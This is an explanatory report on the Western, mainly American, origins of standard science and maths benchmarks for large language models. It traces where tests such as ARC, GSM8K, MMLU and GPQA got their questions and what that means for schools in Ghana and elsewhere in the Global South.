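# Geographic Underrepresentation of the Global South in Science and Maths Benchmarks for Large Language Models

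## What science and maths benchmarks are, and four ways a region can be missing from them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Many of the best-known science and maths benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of school and university questions. Most of those questions come from the West. In *NSMQ Riddles*, Boateng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that few of the usual educational datasets come from the Global South, particularly Africa. Their own benchmark draws on a Ghanaian school quiz.

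School mathematics is no longer hard for the strongest models. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, produced with the help of the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But a model that can solve every problem in a chemistry syllabus may still give an answer under a name that the local examiner does not use, or explain it by a method that the pupil has not learned. It is still unclear what scores on the standard tests mean in a given school system.

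### Making and scoring a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the answer key.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Of these, 43.3% used new questions written by people, 42.6% used data from older benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing material (many mixed their sources). Reuse matters for geography because a test assembled from older tests inherits any slant they had. Convenience matters too. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the makers took all their questions from datasets that were easy to access,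 and exam papers are easier to access when the exam board puts clean digital copies online than when they circulate as photocopies.

A benchmark also has an answer key and a rule for comparing a model's answer with it. Exact match, which at least partly determined the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, requires the listed answer word for word. Fuzzy match also accepts an answer that contains the listed one or is contained in it. Boateng and colleagues, who report both, give the example of a model answering "tissues" when the listed answer is "tissue", which only fuzzy match accepts. But fuzzy match can also accept wrong answers, such as "acid" for "nucleic acid".

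Under either rule, a correct answer fails if it uses a name that isn't in the key. Boateng and colleagues therefore wrote out alternative answers by hand. For one riddle whose answer is the formula SO₂, they list "SO2" and "Sulphur (IV) Oxide". If the list stopped there, a model that replied "sulfur dioxide", the usual name in American textbooks, would fail under both rules. A correct answer in West African style fails in the same way against an American key.

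The last step is the reported percentage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separates two things that this figure might mean. In NIST's *New Report* (2026), benchmark accuracy is performance on the very questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of questions like them. Suppose that a model answers 200 of 250 questions correctly, a score of 80%. The usual standard error for generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here that comes to √(0.8 × 0.2) / √250, or about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 75% to 85%. (Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.)

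The interval applies only to "questions like them". If all 250 questions came from American textbooks, it covers other American textbook questions. Adding a thousand more of the same kind would narrow the interval but give no more information about performance on a Ghanaian exam paper.

### Who uses the scores

Developers advertise benchmark scores when they release a model, but other people use the scores in different ways. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. The academics mostly accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress. The product and policy staff often found them inadequate for real decisions. They used them more to rule models out than to choose them, and a high score did not guarantee deployment. Benchmarks can rule out a model only if they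 test something relevant to its use. If nobody tests a model on the West African syllabus, a school in Accra could buy it even though it handles that syllabus badly, because there would be no low score that might have stopped the sale.

Some buyers are less careful with benchmark scores. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 City of Amsterdam staff for *From Values to Benchmarks*. Even technical staff did not know what MMLU was (it is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects) and could not connect its scores to their own work. Yet they said raw scores would incline them to pick the top-scoring model. This is a small group from one city, but a ministry of education with fewer technical staff would probably find the scores no easier to interpret.

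Governments use benchmarks both to buy AI systems and to regulate them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance of January 2026, mentions procurement among the decisions that good evaluations should inform. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra legal duties, if it has high-impact capabilities. Regulators may assess these capabilities with "indicators and benchmarks". The law also presumes them in models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so benchmarks are one of several ways to establish them. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the same law, calls for benchmarks that strongly predict a model's generality. One proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* is to condense the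 scores from a set of existing benchmarks into a single low-dimensional measure. If most of those benchmarks are Western, the resulting measure of generality will be mostly Western too.

### Four senses of underrepresentation

People who say that a benchmark underrepresents Africa may be referring to any of four things. The first is the source curriculum, meaning the syllabus, exam or textbook the questions came from. The second is who wrote the questions, and where those people live and went to school. The third is the places, local names, foods and currencies the questions mention. The fourth is the language the questions are written in. A question can easily represent Africa in some of these ways but not others, as an invented example from school physics will show.

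Suppose a writer in Ohio takes an American textbook problem about a pickup truck leaving Columbus and changes it to "A trotro leaves Kumasi from rest and reaches 20 m/s in 10 s. What is its acceleration?" A trotro is a Ghanaian shared minibus. A translator later puts the question into Twi, a major Ghanaian language. A teacher in Kumasi also writes a plainer question from the Ghanaian syllabus, "A body starts from rest and reaches 20 m/s in 10 s. What is its acceleration?" The answer to both questions is 2 m/s².

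| Question | Source curriculum | Author | Place mentioned | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trotro | American | American | Ghana | English |
| The body starting from rest | Ghanaian | Ghanaian | None | English |
| The trotro, translated | American | American, with a Ghanaian translator | Ghana | Twi |

An audit that searched for place names would count both trotro questions as Ghanaian but miss the one that a Ghanaian teacher wrote for Ghanaian pupils. An audit of languages would count only the Twi version as Ghanaian, although Ghana's senior high schools teach and examine physics in English. Language would matter much more for a primary school in Tanzania, where children learn in Swahili. All three questions need the same single division, so a competent model will probably get them all right. A region can therefore be absent from a test in one or more senses without affecting the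 score, and experiments are needed to show which absences do affect it.

In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and they traced all 117 to a single contributor. A count of the places mentioned would make Colombia look very well represented in SimpleQA, but a model could answer all 117 correctly while knowing nothing about Colombia except some dates.

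### What a score can support

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies it to AI with an example from mathematics. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

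Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid benchmark for grade-school maths, and there is little reason to doubt it as a measure of the arithmetic that American children learn. But a head teacher in Kumasi might take a high GSM8K score as grounds for letting a model mark chemistry papers. Marking means following a pupil's working, knowing which steps earn marks, recognising the names that examiners accept, and giving partial credit for a half-right answer. GSM8K contains no chemistry, and its metric checks only the final answer, so a model could score highly on it and still mark poorly. The head teacher could test this by having the model mark a batch of real scripts and comparing its marks with those of experienced examiners. Salaudeen and colleagues would class this check under criterion validity, or agreement with an accepted standard. They also warn against discarding a measurement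 because it cannot support a grand claim. The GSM8K score remains good evidence about arithmetic, and a model that failed at arithmetic would be a bad choice for marking any paper that involves calculation.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make even a modest claim unreliable, because the model may have memorised the answers. Bean and colleagues note that models scored significantly lower on a fresh set of questions similar to GSM8K's, which probably means that contamination had raised the original scores. This complicates comparisons between regions. A famous American benchmark has had years to spread across the internet, so a model is more likely to have seen its answers than those of a new test from Ghana or Kenya. If the model does worse on the new test, the cause could be an unfamiliar curriculum or the lack of leaked answers, and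 the difference in scores alone does not show which.

### What differs between school systems

The most important exam in anglophone West Africa is the West African Senior School Certificate Examination (WASSCE), which pupils in Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Liberia and The Gambia take at the end of secondary school. The West African Examinations Council runs it, and universities in the region use its grades for admission. Science requirements vary by country. According to Clark's *School Examinations and Curricula in Anglophone West Africa*, around 2014 every Ghanaian candidate sat a core paper in integrated science and could add further sciences as electives. Gambian candidates had to take one science subject, and Nigeria's new curriculum had no science among its four core subjects.

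Syllabuses teach the same laws of physics in Accra and Chicago, but each sets its own order of topics. A tutor who explains motion with calculus is correct but doesn't help a pupil who will learn calculus next year. Units and constants can change the answer itself. The weight of a 5-kilogram mass is 50 newtons in an exam paper that tells candidates to take gravitational acceleration as 10 m/s², and 49 in one that uses 9.8. Exact-match scoring will fail a model that assumes the wrong value. Naming conventions also differ, so "sulphur dioxide" can be marked wrong if the answer key says "sulphur(IV) oxide". Examiners expect different amounts of working, and word problems assume that the reader knows what a trotro or a quarterback is.

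Benchmark questions taken from exams keep features of the exams they were written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American maths competition taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that work out neatly by hand, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles less convenient numbers.

Educational testers call part of this "opportunity to learn". The glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as whether people taking a test have been taught its content and have had experience of the language and majority culture it represents. This is a question of fairness to pupils, and with a language model it becomes one of fairness to the people who use it. A model trained on thousands of American worked solutions and few West African ones may tutor an American child better than a West African child, even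 if both ask about the same chemical reaction.

### "Western" and "Global South"

"Western" usually refers to the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The Global South is, loosely, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and most of Asia. Researchers differ on which countries it includes, so a percentage for "the Global South" means little without a list of the countries counted.

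China and India belong to the Global South on this definition, and both set their own national entrance exams, which millions of candidates sit. Including questions from those exams makes a benchmark less Western without making it more representative of a country like Ghana. There is no obvious reason why a high score on a Chinese university entrance paper should predict performance on the WASSCE any better than a high score on an American one. Results for China and India are therefore best kept separate from results for smaller countries.

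Moldova is one of Europe's poorer countries, so it does not fit with the rich West, but it is not counted as part of the Global South either. If models do as poorly on Moldovan material as they do on Somali material, the cause may have less to do with the South than with being a small country that little has been written about online.

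## Where the standard science and maths tests come from

Some makers of the standard tests collected existing questions from exam papers, competitions and textbooks, and the rest paid or invited people to write new ones. A collected question has a source curriculum in the ordinary sense, because somebody set it for pupils following a syllabus. If a new question has no source curriculum, the best clue to its origin is the person who wrote it.

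### School science

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, has 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13. The questions come from real school tests, and *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) lists 21 sources for them. Nineteen are American: a national survey of pupils' attainment and eighteen entries for state tests, with Maryland's listed twice. The other two are TIMSS, a study that gives the same maths and science questions to pupils in many countries, and an anonymous partner code-named Mercury.

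Mercury supplied 5,128 of ARC's questions, about two-thirds. Clark and colleagues do not say where Mercury operates, but it is probably American, since they describe ARC's subject areas as topics taught in US elementary and middle schools. The American tests supplied 2,448 questions, nearly half of them from Massachusetts and New York. TIMSS supplied 211, under 3%. Ghanaian pupils took part in TIMSS in 2003, 2007 and 2011, and ARC draws on all three rounds, so they may have answered a few of ARC's questions.

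Two other school science tests draw on American teaching material. The lessons and questions in Textbook Question Answering (TQA) come from CK-12, a Californian non-profit that publishes free textbooks. Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, count 26,260 questions in TQA, for grades 6 to 8. Their own benchmark, ScienceQA, has 21,208 multiple-choice questions for grades 1 to 12, which they downloaded from IXL, an American learning website. These questions follow California's content standards. One of the skills ScienceQA tests is identifying the countries of Africa, so the continent appears as a topic for American pupils.

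For OpenBookQA, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write new questions. They accepted only workers from North America. Each worker received one of 1,326 elementary science facts, such as that metal conducts heat, and combined it with a piece of common knowledge to write a question with four options. If two simple computer programs both got the question wrong, five other workers tried it, and the researchers kept it only if at least four got it right. Of 8,140 questions, 2,183 failed this last check.

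"Common knowledge" in OpenBookQA therefore means what North American crowdworkers know. One question asks which object would let the most heat through, and the options include a steel spoon in a cafeteria, cotton candy and a Calvin Klein hat. A pupil in Kumasi who had never heard of Calvin Klein could still choose the spoon. But if a Ghanaian had written a question about a coal pot, the small charcoal stove found in many Ghanaian kitchens, it would have been discarded if two of the five North American checkers had not known what a coal pot was and had guessed wrong.

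### School and competition maths

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They hired freelancers through Upwork to write the first thousand, then used the data-labelling company Surge AI for the rest. They do not say which countries the writers lived in. The writers also received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which they could use unchanged, edit or ignore. Some GSM8K problems may therefore reflect GPT-3's training text more than the writers' schooling.

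The sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print look mostly American. People sell milk by the gallon, buy soda in 12-packs and pay in dollars, although one problem measures dog food in kilograms. This is weak evidence about the writers, because a contractor in Nairobi or Manila who was working for an American client might also have chosen dollars. (Other researchers have since rewritten GSM8K problems for several countries.)

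MATH is a set of 12,500 competition problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) lists the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME among the sources. The AMCs are multiple-choice contests for American high-school pupils, and those who do well go on to the AIME. Many of the problems were already on a web page of US contests. Hendrycks and colleagues also released a large collection of practice material for training models, including more than 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons. A developer who used both would be training and testing a model on American material.

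Researchers also use recent papers from the AIME, a contest run by the Mathematical Association of America, as a benchmark in their own right. The 2025 contest had two papers of 15 problems each, according to *USA* (2026), a study of how to train language agents. Every answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. This makes scoring very easy because graders don't have to account for alternative names or units.

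### University and expert-level tests

MMLU covers 57 subjects, of which 19 are in science, technology, engineering and maths. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions from free sources online. Their sources include practice questions for the GRE, a test for entry to American graduate schools, and for the US medical licensing exam. They compare some of the high-school questions to Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. They also took questions meant for readers of Oxford University Press books, so part of MMLU may be British.

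The American slant shows in small ways. When Hendrycks and colleagues discuss elementary maths, they test GPT-3's knowledge of PEMDAS, the acronym American children learn for the order of operations. Pupils in Ghana and Nigeria learn the same rule as BODMAS, so a tutor that kept saying PEMDAS would confuse a class in Accra.

*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tests university-level science with 869 problems copied from ten textbooks in physics, chemistry and maths, and 103 from course exams. The textbooks come from American and British publishers. Two books on physical chemistry by Peter Atkins of Oxford supplied 181 of the problems. Some problems use American units, such as feet for the height of a silo and degrees Fahrenheit for the temperature of a cup of coffee. Still, a university textbook is less tied to one country than a school exam is. Students in many countries use Halliday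 and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, one of the ten, so a physics student in Accra may well have solved the same problems.

The more recent expert-level tests consist of new questions. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% after more than half an hour online, compared with 65% for people who had or were working towards a PhD in it. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reports that GPQA's makers also recruited through Upwork. As with GSM8K, the writers' countries are unknown.

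*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew on a wider range of contributors. Two American bodies, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, organised it, but they invited experts anywhere to submit questions, and nearly 1,000 people from about 50 countries contributed. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving AI agents, describes the exam as having 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions on subjects from topology to linguistics. FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2024, takes a similar approach but covers only mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians from over a dozen countries wrote its problems, which are at or near research level and have answers that a computer can check.

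### How American the list is

The table puts the twelve tests together. "Not stated" means that the makers do not give a country.

| Test | Year | Source curriculum or competition | Who wrote the questions | Country | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2018 | US school tests, TIMSS, anonymous partner | Exam setters | US for most named sources; partner not stated | Multiple choice |
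| TQA | 2017 | CK-12 school textbooks | Textbook writers | US | Multiple choice |
| ScienceQA | 2022 | IXL exercises, California standards | IXL's writers | US | Multiple choice |
| OpenBookQA | 2018 | List of elementary science facts | Mechanical Turk workers | North America | Multiple choice |
| GSM8K | 2021 | None | Contractors, with suggestions from GPT-3 | Not stated | Number |
| MATH | 2021 | AMC, AIME and other contests | Contest setters | US | Short exact answer |
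| AIME | Yearly | AIME | Contest setters | US | Whole number, 0 to 999 |
| MMLU (science and maths) | 2020 | Free practice questions, such as those for the GRE | Exam and textbook writers | Not stated; most named exams are American | Multiple choice |
| SciBench | 2023 | University textbooks and course exams | Textbook authors and lecturers | Not stated; US and British publishers | Number |
| GPQA | 2023 | None | Experts hired through Upwork | Not stated | Multiple choice |
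| FrontierMath | 2024 | None | Research mathematicians | Over a dozen countries | Answer a computer can check |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | None | Volunteer experts | About 50 countries | Multiple choice or short answer |

It is fair to call these tests "overwhelmingly" Western in their source curricula. Seven of the twelve (ARC, TQA, ScienceQA, MATH, AIME, MMLU and SciBench) took their questions from existing exams, contests or textbooks. All seven relied mainly on American material, if Mercury is American and if the rest of MMLU resembles the exams named in its paper. None used a school syllabus from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Asia.

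Eight of the twelve tests are probably North American in origin, two are of unknown origin, and two are international. Of the five tests with newly written questions, only OpenBookQA had writers who were definitely all in North America. GSM8K and GPQA had writers who could have lived anywhere that Upwork or Surge AI operates, and the two newest tests had writers from many countries. The count of eight slightly overstates the variety of American sources, because MATH includes old AIME problems.

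"American" is also more accurate than "Western". The table does not include the French baccalauréat, the German Abitur or the British A-level, and the clearest British contribution is the two Atkins textbooks. European developers use the American questions too. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares an Italian model with its rivals partly on a machine-translated version of ARC, which includes questions from a Massachusetts state test that pupils in Milan, like those in Kumasi, do not sit.

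A different choice of tests would change the count a little. The International Mathematical Olympiad, another contest on which companies have tested their models, takes its problems from proposals by the competing countries and follows no national syllabus. AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, includes maths from the American SAT and the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. Researchers still use it, as *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) shows. But neither the Olympiad nor the Gaokao adds questions from an African school system.

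### The exams in the GPT-4 report

Boateng and colleagues support their complaint about Western tests by claiming that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, none of the academic benchmarks it reported results for came from Africa.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirms this. Its main table of exams includes the American bar exam, the LSAT for law schools, the SAT, the GRE and fifteen Advanced Placement exams. It also has a medical self-assessment, three exams for sommeliers, and programming problems from the websites LeetCode and Codeforces. Twelve entries test science or maths:

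- SAT Math and the quantitative part of the GRE
- Advanced Placement exams in biology, chemistry, physics, environmental science, calculus and statistics
- the AMC 10 and AMC 12
- the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad and a local round of the US National Chemistry Olympiad

American organisations set all twelve. The clearest foreign entry in the table is Codeforces, a contest site that began in Russia. OpenAI also reported scores on seven ready-made benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and none of the seven came from an African school system.

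The report does include African languages, since OpenAI machine-translated MMLU into Swahili and Afrikaans, among others. The questions stayed the same, so the Swahili version tests whether GPT-4 can answer mostly American practice questions in Swahili. The claim by Boateng and colleagues is therefore right about where the questions come from, but not about every way a test might represent Africa.

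It also singles out Africa, but OpenAI's table has no national school exam from India, China, Brazil, France or Germany either. Readers had to guess from American results how GPT-4 would do on any secondary-school syllabus outside the United States.

### Why the makers used American material

The simplest reason so many of the questions are American is that they were easy to get. The students who compiled MMLU used questions that were free online, and many of the problems in MATH were on one public web page. For the exams in its GPT-4 report, OpenAI used public official past papers, or practice papers in study guides that it bought. By contrast, Boateng and colleagues obtained their Ghanaian quiz questions as PDFs through a school that competes in the quiz. They converted the files with text-recognition software and corrected the errors by hand.

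Even American exam questions were hard to find. Clark and colleagues spent several months searching for ARC's questions, and note that most exam boards release only a few practice tests. Permission was also a problem. ARC includes questions from an earlier AI contest run by the same institute, but only about 60% of the contest's questions could be released publicly. Given these difficulties with American exams, it is not surprising that the Seattle team did not also ask examiners in Accra or Lagos.

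Language and scoring are the other usual explanations. The language barrier kept some material out. Cobbe and colleagues knew of a set of 210,000 Chinese primary-school maths problems, far larger than GSM8K, but could not test their methods on it because of the language barrier and the lack of worked solutions in words. Kraft and colleagues found that all but one of 30 popular question-answering benchmarks were only in English. Multiple-choice tests save money because a computer can mark them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because free-form answers are hard to score and have no standard measure.

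These two explanations work well for Senegal or Brazil, where pupils sit exams in French or Portuguese, but not for Ghana or Nigeria, where pupils sit the WASSCE in English. Its science and maths exams include multiple-choice papers, and a researcher could have scored a model on those as easily as on a state test from Ohio. So the absence of West African questions probably has more to do with which papers were easy to download and which exams the benchmark makers already knew. Most of the people who built MMLU were at American universities, and they would have heard of the GRE long before the WASSCE.

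Another advantage of familiar exams is that their human results are well known. Hendrycks and colleagues used the scores of strong candidates on real exams, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, to estimate how well experts would do on MMLU. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE in 2023, which put it in the 80th percentile. American readers can interpret that score immediately. Readers in Lagos could do the same with a WASSCE grade, but fewer of the people who write and review AI papers could.

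Writing new questions avoids the problem of finding old ones, but it is expensive. In 2024 Scale AI paid for GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, to find out whether models had memorised the original. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that payments to workers came to about $180,000. That is roughly $150 a question, including checks and some experiments on difficulty. Scale AI paid $20 to $25 an hour, and teachers in Kumasi might have charged less. But GSM1k was meant to match GSM8K as closely as possible, so a West African version would not have served its purpose.

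Hiring contractors also makes origins harder to trace. Half of the 30 benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues studied used Mechanical Turk, and only 15 of the papers gave any criteria for choosing the workers. Kraft and colleagues found no paper in which a wish for better social representation had motivated the benchmark. Most of the makers wanted harder, newer or more realistic questions and were not trying to control where the questions came from.

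People keep using established tests because a new model can be compared with older models only on tests that the older models have also been tested on. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives comparability with earlier work as its reason for using the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had selected. The study's other tests are AMC and AIME papers and a set of problems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's free online courses. All of these tests are American, and researchers anywhere in the world who wanted to compare their results with the study's would need to use them too.

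Newer tests can also reuse questions from older ones. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Many of them come from MMLU itself, and the rest come from a website of science problems, a set of questions about theorems, and SciBench. The choices that a few students made in 2020, when they were looking for free practice questions, therefore still affect a benchmark published in 2024.

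### What is still in use in late 2026

Several of these tests no longer separate the best models. GPT-4 already scored 96% on the harder part of ARC and 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, which left little room for later models to improve. MATH looked much harder at first. In 2021 the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried got 6.9%, and they estimated that it would be impractical to reach even 40% just by making models bigger. Those figures no longer reflect what leading models can do.

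But researchers still use the worn-out tests to check small models or compare training methods. In October 2026, *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* used GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and AMC and AIME papers. The Italian comparison, from May 2026, included ARC, GSM8K, AIME and MMLU. Small models matter for African schools because a model that runs on a cheap phone or an offline laptop is more practical where internet access is poor. The old American tests therefore still influence the development of the kind of model that such schools might use.

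For stronger models, researchers prefer contests that are too recent to be in the training data. The AIME supplies new problems every year. *USA* also uses 33 problems from the February 2026 round of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. These newer problems reduce contamination but do not broaden geographic representation, because the tournament, like the AIME, is an American contest for high-school pupils. In science, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described the hardest 198 questions of GPQA as a standard test for leading models in May 2026.

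Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest example of a test that the laboratories still report. The best score on the full exam was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The organisers have also released a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 68% for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, in October 2026. This test is also becoming too easy for the best models, though they still have room to improve.

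Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath have broader geographic origins than earlier tests, but only in who wrote the questions. A Nigerian chemist who submits a question to Humanity's Last Exam has to make it too hard for the best models, so it will have little in common with what Nigerian pupils learn at school. The best-known tests included question writers from the rest of the world only after moving beyond school subjects. For school science and maths, researchers who want a familiar English-language benchmark still mostly have to choose among American exams, American contests and word problems priced in dollars.

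## Counting countries: audits of benchmark content and authorship

The evidence that most standard science and maths tests are American came from the makers' own descriptions of a dozen tests. Other researchers have done larger counts, some by searching the questions for places, spellings and units, and others by recording where the makers of datasets work. Their results mostly agree with this finding, but several of the counts are weaker evidence about science and maths than they first appear.

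### Places named in the questions

Kraft and colleagues chose their 30 question-answering benchmarks by popularity. Twenty were the most cited benchmarks with an active leaderboard, and the other ten appeared often in developers' reports on leading models. They also analysed the questions in 20 of the 30. Where a benchmark had no links to Wikipedia, they used a program to search the text for people, places and other things with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then looked up each one's location.

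Most of the coordinates were in North America and Western Europe. The clearest figures come from general-knowledge benchmarks. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, 56% of the location names were the United States and 9% were the United Kingdom.

Kraft and colleagues give no such percentages for the science and maths tests, and their results for these tests rest on small numbers. They found 554 sets of coordinates in ScienceQA, 111 in ARC, 77 in GSM8K, 57 in OpenBookQA and 28 in GPQA, which was too few to map. ScienceQA also mentions American states 317 times. The audit has no location results for MATH or MMLU, two of the best-known tests. Kraft and colleagues left out MATH because it would have needed specialist knowledge, and MMLU yielded fewer than 100 matches, mostly for things like cell types.

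Maths questions rarely name a place, and this method can also go wrong when they name a person. Word problems are full of characters with only a first name, yet the program matched 480 real people and 99 fictional ones in GSM8K. It probably mistook some ordinary characters for celebrities. The most common occupations among the matched men included several kinds of athlete, which fits this explanation. Because Kraft and colleagues also looked up people's countries of origin, a false match could add a country that the problem never mentioned. This may be why GSM8K produced 1,239 location names but only 77 sets of coordinates.

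Kraft and colleagues' findings from reading the papers are more reliable. Of the 29 papers that used human annotators (people who write or check questions and answers), 17 gave no information about who they were. Only four papers, including those for OpenBookQA and MATH, mentioned a country or region, and all four named the United States, Canada or North America. None gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers, and researchers at the University of Washington co-wrote eight. Both institutions are in Seattle. Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the benchmark makers' backgrounds explain which places appear in the questions, because too few papers disclose those backgrounds.

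### Spelling, dates and units

A question that names no place may still show signs of where it came from. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 text benchmarks for four kinds of marker: spellings such as "color" or "colour", the order of day and month, the 12-hour or 24-hour clock, and units such as miles or kilometres. American forms made up most of the markers found in every benchmark, from 62.4% to 94.4%.

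Much of this comes from spelling. The table shows the results for the five maths, science and academic tests with spelling excluded. SVAMP is a set of simple word problems made by altering existing ones.

| Test | Questions with any marker, including spelling | American share of markers, excluding spelling |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP | 9.3% | 80.0% |
| MMLU | 26.6% | 66.9% |
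| MMLU-Pro | 37.8% | 47.3% |
| ARC (harder part) | 18.7% | 22.5% |

The audit rates ARC as the least American of the five, although nearly all its named sources are American school tests. This is probably because American science lessons use metric units. A researcher who judged ARC by its units alone would get its origin wrong. The audit could also mistake Ghanaian or Nigerian text for American, because it counts the 12-hour clock as American and people in Ghana and Nigeria also say "7 pm". Nayeem and Rafiei say that their labels describe conventions, not the nationality of the writers.

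They also checked whether conventions can affect marking. In DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, they took 12 correct answers and changed only the spelling or the order of the date. The exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample is very small, and the result does not apply to the tests in the table. A model answers ARC and MMLU by choosing an option and GSM8K by giving a number, so spellings such as "colour" can't lower its score.

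Nayeem and Rafiei read the documentation for the 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. For all 16, they could check where the content came from. The makers also mentioned an intended use or audience for each, but never specified it in a form that others could inspect. A school in Kumasi can therefore find out that ARC came from American tests, but not which pupils or school systems its scores are meant to represent.

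### Where the makers work

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced 3,916 public datasets used to train models to 659 organisations in 67 countries. For each dataset, they recorded the organisations that released it and the country where each had its headquarters. The total includes 3,717 text datasets. Developers use most of these to teach a language model to follow instructions after its first round of training.

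Organisations in North America and Europe produced 93% of the text, 61% of the hours of speech and 60% of the hours of video. Organisations in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2% of each. Organisations in Asia produced 39% of the hours of speech, mainly because of one very large dataset built from YouTube.

These percentages measure the amount of data, not the number of datasets, so a carefully checked set of 500 Twi sentences would barely affect them when compared with millions of sentences collected from the web. The percentages also exclude the private data that companies train on, which may be more or less diverse.

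Longpre and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset production was across countries with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every country produces the same amount and approaches 1 when a single country produces nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. The number of countries with at least one dataset had risen every year, but none of the three coefficients had changed significantly since 2013.

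A hypothetical example shows how the number of contributing countries and the concentration of datasets can rise together. Suppose ten countries produce 100 datasets, with one country making 91 and the others one each. The Gini coefficient is 0.81. Ten more countries then contribute one dataset each, while the leading country's total rises from 91 to 181. The number of countries has doubled, but the Gini coefficient has risen to about 0.86.

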